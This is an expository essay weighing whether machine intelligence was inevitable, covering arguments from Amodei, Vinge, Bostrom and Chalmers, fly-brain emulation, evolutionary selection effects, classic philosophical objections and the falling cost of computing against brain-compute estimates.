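# Was Artificial Intelligence Inevitable? Computers, Neural Networks, Data and Cheap Hardware

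## The argument and what "inevitable" means

The ingredients argument is the claim that digital computers, knowledge of neural networks (programs loosely modelled on nerve cells), large stores of data and cheap hardware together made machine intelligence unavoidable, no matter who built it. Machine intelligence here means any computer system that does work that a person would need to think to do, from proving a theorem to answering a letter. Some people who accept the argument have in mind the chatbots and coding systems of the 2020s, while others mean a future machine that outdoes people at everything.

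In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", or arguably even earlier, when people first learned to control fire. By powerful AI he means a future system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run in millions of copies. He argues that making such a system is very simple, because it emerges almost by itself from enough data and raw computation. He also argues that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if every democratic country held back, authoritarian ones would carry on. Amodei nonetheless called for a slowdown in September 2026, and he calls the belief that doom is inevitable false.

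A few months earlier, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) had made a broader claim in *The future of AI is already written*, published on the website of their company, Mechanize, which hopes to automate whole jobs. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and say that barriers can only delay the water. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives will lead people to invent much the same things, in much the same order and way, whatever anyone now chooses. As evidence, they cite inventions that several people made independently, and they conclude that machines will eventually take over virtually all human jobs. Both essays come from people with a business interest in the answer, so their arguments need checking, but that interest doesn't make them wrong.

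Predictions of this kind are much older than the technology. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites the historian Henry Adams, who used the doubling rate of coal extraction as his model and expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. It credits Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, with the first published statement that machines would inevitably take over progress. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own", Vinge wrote in a January 1983 magazine column, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He allowed one exception, saying that a writer who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between.

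Vinge was at that point surer of the outcome than of how it would come about. Ten years later, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave competition as the reason to expect it. Every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage, he argued, that a government which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He concluded that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", where the Singularity is the moment when intelligence greater than human begins to drive progress. But he allowed that it might not be possible. A single nerve cell might compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1992 could be ten billion times too weak. Hardware progress would then level off, and nothing would ever "wake up".

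The philosopher Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, turned the idea into a general principle, the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively cease. Bostrom gives two ways this could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop with any amount of effort, or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while other research continued. He treats only the end point as fixed. In a rerun of history, the Industrial Revolution might have happened at another time and place, or invention might have continued only slowly. Fisher and Severini class Bostrom as a weaker believer than Vinge, since he treats the arrival of superhuman intelligence as likely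 under conditions that nobody can guarantee in advance.

### What the ingredients do

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and uses a fixed rule to turn the sum into the number it passes on. Changing a weight can therefore change the output. For example, if 2 and 3 arrive over connections with weights 0.5 and 1, the sum is 4.

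Training adjusts those weights step by step. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves it slightly in that direction. It repeats this with more examples, an enormous number of times. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, then usually trained further to follow instructions and solve tasks.

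All of this is done through arithmetic, and one arithmetic operation on a computer is called a FLOP. Engineers measure the computation used in training in total FLOP and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second will perform about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a hundred days. The data supply the examples, the network design determines what the computer adjusts, and the price of hardware determines how much adjusting a given budget can buy.

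### Four premises

Neither Amodei nor the Mechanize founders set the argument out step by step. Pieced together from their essays and from Vinge and Bostrom, it seems to need four premises:

1. Intelligence does not need biology. Its substrate, meaning the physical material in which a process runs, can be silicon as well as living neurons.
2. The ingredients accumulate for reasons of their own. People make faster chips and store more data for business, war, science or amusement, whether or not anyone wants a thinking machine.
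3. Once the ingredients exist, someone combines them.
4. Nobody can prevent this permanently.

If all four hold, machine intelligence appears sooner or later, as long as civilisation continues. This proviso covers both Bostrom's condition that research not cease and Vinge's exception for nuclear war.

Barnett and colleagues devote only half a sentence to biology, saying that a machine can in principle perform any task. Vinge discussed it more fully, reporting that participants at an August 1992 workshop generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates. But the workshop was titled "How We Will Build a Machine That Thinks", and Vinge admitted that few doubters were likely to attend.

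The premise about ingredients lets Amodei extend his argument back to the transistor, because it implies that AI could come closer without anyone aiming at it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges this reasoning by arguing that technology and society shape each other. One of its examples is that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got its funding from technology companies and from entrepreneurs who had done well out of the dot-com era. Military ambitions in the United States and China have mattered too. This is fair as history, but it may be less damaging to Amodei's argument than it looks. A defender can reply that the wish for profit and the fear of rival states would have existed in almost any version of the twentieth century. The objection has force where the money or the institution was so unusual that a slightly different history would have lacked it.

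Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that the computing power to train a model at the level of GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, only became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so the gap between ingredients and finished system was short, about two years. But this is one case, and it comes from a world in which well-funded people were already looking for exactly this use of the chips. It does not show how long the ingredients would have gone unused if nobody had been looking.

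The important word in the last premise is "permanently". Barnett and colleagues concede that people can delay a technology, so a ban that held for fifty years would not contradict their position. This makes the premise easier to defend but hard to test, since no finite delay could refute it.

### Inevitable, likely and hard to stop

Philosophers and historians of science judge whether an outcome was inevitable by asking what would have happened if earlier events had gone differently. This test is stricter than ordinary speech, where "inevitable" may mean little more than that a thing happened and nobody stopped it. An outcome is inevitable if it would still have come about under a wide range of changes to earlier events, and contingent if small or plausible changes would have prevented or altered it. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, credits the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem with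 defining contingency this way, as sensitivity to initial conditions. Her *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009) describes the two as degrees of stability, so one outcome can be more inevitable than another.

In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), John Beatty describes a marble at the bottom of a bowl. It could have rolled there from anywhere on the rim, and nobody who finds it can tell where it started. If the marble is instead balanced on top of an overturned bowl, the slightest push decides where it ends up. The stream in the Mechanize essay is like the marble inside the bowl.

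Whether an event was inevitable is a separate question from whether everything has a cause. Bouterse uses the example of the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914. Even if the laws of nature fixed his death down to the last atom, it still makes sense to say that he could have survived and that the First World War might then not have happened, because worlds almost identical to ours that morning may have gone on very differently. If the war would have come in those worlds too, it was inevitable in the strict sense. Bouterse asks whether possible histories converge or diverge, and they can do either whether or not the world involves chance.

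Something can be possible and never happen, which is why Bostrom needs a conjecture to get from "possible" to "will happen". "Likely" is closer to "inevitable" but still different. A laboratory might need the approval of one official, who is 95% certain to give it, in a country where nobody else would ever pay for such a place. The laboratory is very likely to be built, but it is not inevitable, because if that official refused, nobody else would build it. "Hard to stop" describes a situation that already exists. Amodei writes that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable. That could be true of 2026 and still leave open whether AI would have started at all if the 1950s had gone differently.

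A claim of inevitability needs a starting date, because an outcome can be open in 1900 and settled by 1990 if people take some paths and abandon others in between. Bouterse argues that, for someone who believes in contingency, the science of 2065 was much more fixed in 2015 than in 1915. This happens through path dependence, in which early and sometimes accidental choices make later alternatives harder to adopt.

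Barnett and colleagues write about choices that people make now, so their claim of inevitability starts in 2025. Amodei's starts with the transistor, in 1947, or with fire, hundreds of thousands of years ago. These are very different claims, because the earlier the starting date, the more could have gone differently. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) lists developments that led to digital AI, including one particular line of primates, symbolic language, the industrial revolution, semiconductor physics and the economic structures that rewarded large-scale computing. It concludes that slight changes along the way might have led to very different outcomes, even though many of the building blocks of intelligence are common in nature. Someone who thinks AI became inevitable in 1947 can accept nearly all of that, because most of those developments had already happened, but someone who thinks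 it was inevitable from the first use of fire has to explain why so few of them mattered.

The date also changes how much support the premise about ingredients needs. By 2015 the chips and the web existed, so the premise was true. In 1947 someone who believed AI was inevitable would have had to show that cheap chips and a worldwide store of text were coming anyway.

In *Contingency and history* (2016), Kim Sterelny finds that outcomes tend to be robust when they arise from the behaviour of whole populations within fairly stable institutions, and that an important source of contingency is command and control, where a few people decide for everyone. By that standard, a chip market with millions of customers looks robust, while a research programme that depends on one ministry's budget or one founder's money looks fragile.

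### Two calculations

Suppose that each of the four premises is 90% likely to be true and that they are independent, meaning that whether one is true doesn't affect the probability of the others. The chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656, or about 66%, even though each premise looks rather safe on its own. This figure is the probability that the argument holds. It is only a minimum for the probability of machine intelligence, which might still arrive for some other reason if a premise fails.

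Vinge reasoned in the opposite direction. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become intelligent themselves, large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. Having several routes made him more confident. If each route had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that all four fail would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, so the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 94%. But only one of the routes is plainly a machine that thinks on its own, so the 94% applies to a vaguer outcome than the one most people argue about.

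Both the percentages and the assumption that the routes are independent are invented. Vinge says that all the routes except the biological one depend on better hardware. Suppose hardware has a 62.5% chance of becoming good enough, and each of those three routes then has an independent 80% chance of succeeding, but no chance otherwise. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the three works is now 0.625 × (1 − 0.2³) = 0.62. Adding the biological route, which remains independent, gives 1 − 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.81. The total has fallen from 94% to 81%, although no single route has become less likely. If all four routes succeeded or failed together, it would be 50%.

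Connections between the premises usually raise the chance that all four are true. For example, the demand for computing that produces the ingredients may also guarantee that someone will combine them. That would leave only three uncertain premises and raise the chance to about 73%. If the four premises were either all true or all false, the chance would be 90%. The premises could also work against each other, for example if computing power grew so fast that frightened governments imposed lasting bans. The chance would then fall below 66%, but never below 60%, because if each premise has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of the four fails is at most 40%.

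### Existence, timing and form

How inevitable an outcome looks depends partly on how one describes it. If every ticket in a lottery has been sold, somebody is bound to win, but who wins is a matter of luck. Joseph Martin's *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* (2013) sorts claims about contingency in science by which elements of science they call contingent, in what way, and upon what. An argument about AI should distinguish at least the existence of machine intelligence, its timing, and its form (large neural networks, mostly trained on text and run on silicon chips). The four premises, if true, support only the claim that machine intelligence was bound to exist.

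Writers who believe in some sort of inevitability disagree a good deal about when, how and in what form technologies arrive. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but he left its form open. Barnett and colleagues think the order and manner of invention are roughly fixed and only the date can shift. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Matt Clancy, who writes about research on innovation, argues almost the reverse, that timing, sequence and details can all vary a lot while major technological paradigms tend to appear eventually in some form. Amodei expects powerful AI to resemble today's language models but says its design might differ.

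By December 2026 some machine intelligence plainly exists. Large language models write software and have solved open problems in mathematics. In January, Amodei could report only that models were beginning to make progress on such problems. Whether these systems were inevitable is a question about the past, so historical evidence bears on it directly.

Amodei's sentence about the transistor is in the past tense, but it concerns powerful AI, which he thought in January might be one or two years away and might also be considerably further off. Some parts of his definition, such as proving theorems, now describe real systems. AI that outperforms the most capable people at everything a person can do on a computer is still a forecast, and so is the full automation of work that Barnett and colleagues expect. Evidence that language models were inevitable supports those forecasts only if the four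 premises also hold for the abilities that machines still lack.

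## Whether intelligence can exist without biology

The ingredients argument works only if silicon can support intelligence as well as living neurons can. If it can't, cheaper chips and more text will never produce a thinking machine. Fisher and Severini count this among the three questions that divide people who expect AI to transform society from people who doubt it. Whether a machine mind is possible in principle is a separate question from whether people can build one, because it might be possible but far too hard.

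### Universal computers and the brain

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time. A fixed table of rules determines each step from the symbol on the square and the machine's current state. Turing proved that one such machine, the universal machine, can do the work of any other by reading that machine's table from its own tape and following the rules. Ordinary computers have finite memory but otherwise work the same way, so one laptop can both play chess and do accounts. Given enough time and memory, a computer can run any procedure that a person can write down exactly.

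If the brain is a physical object, and a computer can calculate closely enough how it will respond to any input, then the computer can respond in the same way. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a short version of this argument in a 2025 speech at the University of Toronto. "The brain is a biological computer," he said, and he asked why a digital computer couldn't do the same things. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* reports that this was his one-sentence summary of why AI will eventually do everything that people can do.

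Turing's result covers only procedures, and in the same paper he proved that no procedure can solve certain well-defined problems, such as telling, for every possible program, whether it will ever print a given symbol. By calling the brain a computer, Sutskever assumes that nothing the brain does depends on solving such problems. He also doesn't say how anyone would find the right program or how long it would take to run.

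The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out with its premises showing:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

He concludes that there will be AI within centuries unless disasters, lack of interest or active prevention stop it. He defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and a machine as a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. To emulate a machine is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

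Someone who believes that a nonphysical mind acts on neurons will reject the claim that the brain is a machine. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that anything nonphysical influences behaviour in a way that nobody could emulate. He adds that the matter is not entirely settled.

The claim about emulation looks weaker to me than the claim about machines would suggest.

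Chalmers supports the idea that intelligence can exist without biology by saying that physics allows microscopic processes to be simulated to any degree of accuracy. But simulating a brain atom by atom might take more computing power than people will ever have, so the practical question is whether a coarser, neuron-by-neuron simulation is good enough.

Chalmers also points out that copying a brain more faithfully does not make it cleverer, so the emulation argument alone does not support forecasts of machines that exceed people at everything. He treated emulation as one of several routes, along with artificial evolution, writing the program by hand and machine learning, which produced today's language models. Of these, he doubted only writing the program by hand.

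### Simulated flies

The fruit fly provides the closest thing to a test of neuron-by-neuron emulation, because neuroscientists have used electron microscope images to make a wiring map, or connectome, of its whole brain and nerve cord. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes an earlier model of the brain in which each neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually leaks charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The modellers took the connection weights from the connectome and fixed the other parameters in advance. The model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions. Researchers also used simulations of the nerve cord to identify a small circuit that generates the walking rhythm.

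The 2026 work joins brain and nerve cord in one network of 172,433 neurons. It keeps every parameter of the earlier model and uses no training, so whatever the network gets right must come from the wiring and those fixed settings. *The cyborg fly* (November 2026) distinguishes reflexes, which survived when the simulation drove engineered actuators, from coordination, which needed stand-ins.

In March, Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, had made a much bolder claim. It said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body and produced several behaviours. The emulation had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the junctions between neurons, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company's chief executive seemed to confirm online that it had "uploaded" a fly. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* recounts that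 neuroscientists asked how the brain model could control a body when it seemed to lack a modelled spinal cord. Eon then explained that it had combined existing models of the brain and the body, which made the objections stronger. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, asked for careful definitions and agreed criteria for success.

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team posted a pointed reply. They connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained the combination, which they called a digital sphinx. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that the worm network could control the fly. Worms have no legs, so the leg control must have come from the training. A simulated fly that walks is therefore poor evidence that the fly's wiring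 produces the walking. The same caution applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which uses the real connectome as the architecture of a controller trained to move the body.

These models are hard to check because a wiring map does not record brain activity. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) explains that air-filled tubes and fat deposits make it difficult to image a whole fly brain at the level of single cells, and that researchers often have to hold the fly's head still, which limits the behaviour they can observe. Even so, untrained models with very crude neurons, connected in the right pattern, reproduce parts of feeding, grooming and walking. Nothing in the results points to an ingredient that a computer could not imitate, but the models' failures mean that one cannot be ruled out, and a human brain has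 roughly 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many as the largest of these networks.

### Evolution as evidence

Brains show that matter can be intelligent. Some people think evolution also shows that intelligence is not too hard to produce. Chalmers argues that evolution made human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to make it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

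This reasoning has a serious gap, which Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined at length in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. Even if intelligence evolved on only 1 in 10^1000 of the planets that have life, its inhabitants would look back and find that evolution had succeeded, just as they would if it succeeded on most planets. Because nobody is around to record the failures, we may learn very little from our own existence about how rare success is. This is called an observation selection effect.

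How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled dispute about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows these rules, and you then learn that your room number is 10 or lower.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people in the relevant group. Heads and tails start out equally likely. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% would be after tails, so finding yourself in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more people in them. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so you start out thinking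 it 100 times as likely, and your room number brings the odds back to even.

Applied to evolution, the Self-Indication Assumption multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily, rather than with difficulty, by 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom note that this would overwhelm even trillion-trillion-to-one evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve, and that many people may object to such confidence when it rests on almost no observation. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved doesn't favor either hypothesis, so one has to look at other animals.

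Octopuses are the best example of intelligence that evolved separately from ours. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses went on to evolve memory, visual communication and tool use, and crows and elephants separately developed impressive abilities of their own. Humans could have existed even if none of these animals had become intelligent, so the selection effect does not explain their abilities. In *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition*, Coombs and Trestman (2025) argue that complex brains evolved independently in vertebrates, cephalopods such as octopuses, and arthropods, the group that includes insects.

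But all these animals inherited neurons from a shared ancestor, so the lucky step might have come before their lines separated. It might also have come later, since only one line reached human-level intelligence, though humans may have prevented others from reaching it by taking over the niche. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record rules out many ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve. That should raise confidence in AI somewhat, but the record is still consistent with human intelligence having required extraordinary luck.

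Even if evolution needed no luck, repeating it on a computer would take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10^25 neurons are alive at any time, based on 10^24 in insects and a tenfold increase to cover other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP for each second of simulated time. Running a billion years of evolution in one year would then require 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 FLOP per second. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10^16. At the rate of progress they cite, tenfold every 6.7 years, a century would bring that to about 10^31, still a million times too slow. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether that would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

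Nobody needed to repeat evolution to build language models. Their success is in one respect better evidence than the success of evolution, because people would still have been here to notice if the models had failed. But language models learn from text that people wrote. Their success shows that silicon can support a great deal of intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence about how hard it would be to produce intelligence without an intelligent species to copy from.

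### Understanding and consciousness

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese. The man matches the symbols against the rules and passes out answers so good that everyone outside takes him for a native speaker. He understands none of it, and Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that the man alone doesn't understand Chinese, but the system made up of the man, the book and the papers does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the whole book and still not understand Chinese.

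Ned Block, another philosopher, made a related point in 1981 by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply for every conversation it could have within a fixed time. It would talk like an intelligent person, but it would only be looking up its replies.

These examples don't imply that machines will fail at any task, since the man in the room and Block's machine both give perfect answers. Chalmers therefore sets both objections aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour, although he also believes that a system that copied the brain's internal computational structure would have real understanding. Behaviour is enough for the ingredients argument, because if a program finds a correct proof, mathematicians have the proof whether or not the program understood it.

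Much of the doubt about minds without biology is about consciousness, the capacity to have experiences such as pain. Searle held that consciousness depends on what brains physically do, and remarked that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But a computer that simulates adding two numbers does add them. Proving theorems and writing software are like addition because they require only a correct result, while pain may be more like rain. Someone can therefore be certain that no chip will ever feel anything and still accept that chips can do all the work of a mathematician.

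A lack of consciousness would limit what machines can do only if some tasks could not be done without it. That is possible, but it needs a separate argument, which neither Searle nor Block gives.

### Objections that predict a limit

Other critics predicted that machines would fall short, and results can count against those predictions. As of late 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. In November 2026, mathematicians used AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reported that the manuscripts came from an unreleased model and contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error. *LLMs are making formal software verification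 feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) described how Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, argued that skill is not a matter of following rules. An experienced driver or chess player sees what the situation calls for but could not write down how. This was a good objection to the AI of the time, which relied largely on rules written by programmers. But Chalmers notes that Dreyfus left open the possibility that the brain is a mechanical system of another kind, such as a neural network. A language model learns to write a good paragraph in training, without being given rules for it. Dreyfus also thought that human skill depends on having a body, and an AI's performance in mathematics and software is a rather poor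 test of that claim.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel studied sets of mathematical rules that a machine could apply and that are rich enough for arithmetic. He proved that if such rules never lead to a contradiction, there is a true statement that they cannot prove. He showed how to construct one, which amounts to "these rules cannot prove this statement". The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine is therefore equal to a human mind, because a person can see that the statement is true, while a machine bound by the rules can never prove it. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument and suggested that brains use quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

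The usual reply is that the person sees only that the statement is true *if* the rules are consistent, which a machine can also prove. To go further, the person would have to know that the rules are consistent. Nobody could know this about rules complicated enough to describe a whole human brain, and people contradict themselves often enough to make such consistency doubtful. Chalmers replies instead that engineers could build a device that exploits Penrose's quantum processes. This protects his own conclusion, but it does not help the ingredients argument, because intelligence would then require hardware other than cheap digital chips.

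The proofs of 2026 show that an algorithm can solve problems that human mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century. They do not directly refute Lucas and Penrose, because Gödel's theorem allows a machine to find any proof that follows the rules, as a computer-checkable proof does. But if people have some power of insight that machines lack, most of mathematics does not seem to require it.

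In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) raise a newer objection. They accept that the brain computes but argue that nobody can feasibly learn its program from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect examples of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She must find a program, below a given size, whose behaviour is human-like noticeably more often than chance, and she needs only a non-negligible chance of finding one.

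The proof by van Rooij and colleagues relies on a puzzle that an earlier theorem had shown to be intractable, meaning that the work needed to solve it grows unmanageably as the inputs get longer. The solver receives examples of yes-or-no questions with their answers and must decide which of two things is true, given a promise that one of them is. Either some small, efficient program answers every question correctly, or no small program does more than negligibly better than guessing. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could feed it the examples, test the resulting program on fresh ones, and repeat this several times. If the best program clearly beat guessing, a perfect program must exist. The method would thus solve the puzzle quickly, which the earlier theorem rules out, so they conclude that no such method exists.

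They conclude from this that systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" and that performance cannot scale up to situations of human complexity. They apply the result to the whole mind and to language, reasoning and problem-solving separately, and say that claims of inevitability are therefore false.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) rebuts the proof by pointing out that its two problems draw their examples from different sources. The examples in Dr. Ingenia's problem come from human behaviour, while those in the puzzle can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly, including one that scrambles its answers with a cryptographic function so that nobody can predict them. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on scrambled answers, because human behaviour has a great deal of structure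 and a learning method can have built-in tendencies that suit it. Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would show that computers cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, which they have done successfully since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

Guerzhoy claims only that van Rooij and colleagues have not proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that he has proved it learnable. In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) asks how the Earth produced creatures that talk if no physical process can feasibly do so. One answer is that such proofs rest on a standard assumption that is false, namely that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve (P ≠ NP). The other is that an exponentially unlikely event happened here, perhaps with a selection effect to explain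 why we see it. He finds the first easier to believe. Someone who accepts the Self-Sampling Assumption might not find the second so absurd, but such luck would not explain why machines then learned to write fluent text as well.

Van Rooij and colleagues can still say that a system that proves theorems does not think like a person, because their own theorem is about resemblance to people. A machine might outdo mathematicians and still be a bad model of how they reason. But their wider prediction, that learned systems would not scale up in reasoning and problem-solving, fits badly with what such systems did in 2026.

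## Cheap computing

Even if silicon can support intelligence, someone has to pay for the computation. Training a network of a given design with the same data and method takes a roughly fixed number of operations, so the cost is that number times the price per operation. If a dollar buys 10^17 floating-point operations (FLOP), a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs $10 million, and only a government or a well-funded company will attempt it. At 10^20 FLOP per dollar, the same run costs $10,000, which a student with a small grant could afford.

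The ingredients argument depends on cheap computing, because when more builders can afford a system, one builder's refusal to make it matters less. The argument also requires the price of computing to fall far enough for many builders to afford a system, and to fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The fall in price since the 1940s

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared 253 computing devices with a person working by hand, who takes about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and about 80 seconds to multiply them. By 2006 the cost of a given amount of computation had fallen by a factor of about seven trillion.

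Nearly all of that fall came after about 1944. Before the Second World War, the productivity of computing rose by around 3% a year, probably no faster than productivity in the economy as a whole. The cost of a computation then fell by 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64% a year after that. These are logarithmic rates, so the time the cost takes to halve is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the rate. That is 1.9 years at 37% and 1.1 years at 64%. At the pre-war rate it would be 23 years.

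Amodei dates the inevitability of powerful AI to the invention of the transistor in 1947. The price of computing began to fall rapidly about three years earlier, in machines built from relays and vacuum tubes, so the fall didn't need the transistor to get started. But computing had become cheaper only slowly for most of the previous century, so a rapid fall is not automatic. Nordhaus describes a single history in which the change from slow to rapid decline happened once, and nobody can tell from that how much later it would have happened without the war.

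Until around 2004, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, a relationship called Dennard scaling, so designers could double the number on a chip without making it run hotter. When this ended, the speed of individual processors stalled, and manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that chips' speed at a single task improved more slowly after about 2005, while the amount of work they could do on many tasks at once kept growing at the old pace until about 2015. The change probably affected neural networks less than most programs, because a computer can do many of their multiplications at the same time.

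Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, found that the performance per dollar of graphics chips doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. For the AI chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025, it estimates growth of 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is about 200 times as fast, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computation. All these figures use the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, and real programs often run well below them.

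### Comparing computers with brains

Some forecasters estimate how many operations per second would match the brain, then work out when an affordable computer will reach that speed. The roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the best-known estimates in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because he knew how much computing robots needed for similar work.

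The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each indicating an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so processing a whole image takes about 100 million instructions. The retina handles about ten images a second, so matching it takes about 10^9 instructions per second. Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives about 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

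Moravec checked his estimate of the whole brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, since Moravec had no separate measurement of how much of the brain a chess player uses.

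Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He gave most weight to an estimate based on counting signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Simple models of how one signal affects the receiving neuron take about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. This gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thinks the same range plausibly covers learning too, and doubts that the brain's other chemical and electrical signals would add much.

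He also reworked the retina method. The retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and signaling when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling from the retina to the brain is also uncertain, since the brain is a thousand to a million times as large, depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

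| Estimate | Calculation | Operations per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, retina | 10^9 × 10^5 | 10^14 |
| Carlsmith, Moravec's retina figure with other scaling factors | 10^9 × (10^3 to 10^6) | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Carlsmith, signals across synapses | (10^13 to 10^15) × (1 to 100) | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, neural-network models of the retina | (10^13 to 10^14) × (10^3 to 10^6) | 10^16 to 10^20 |

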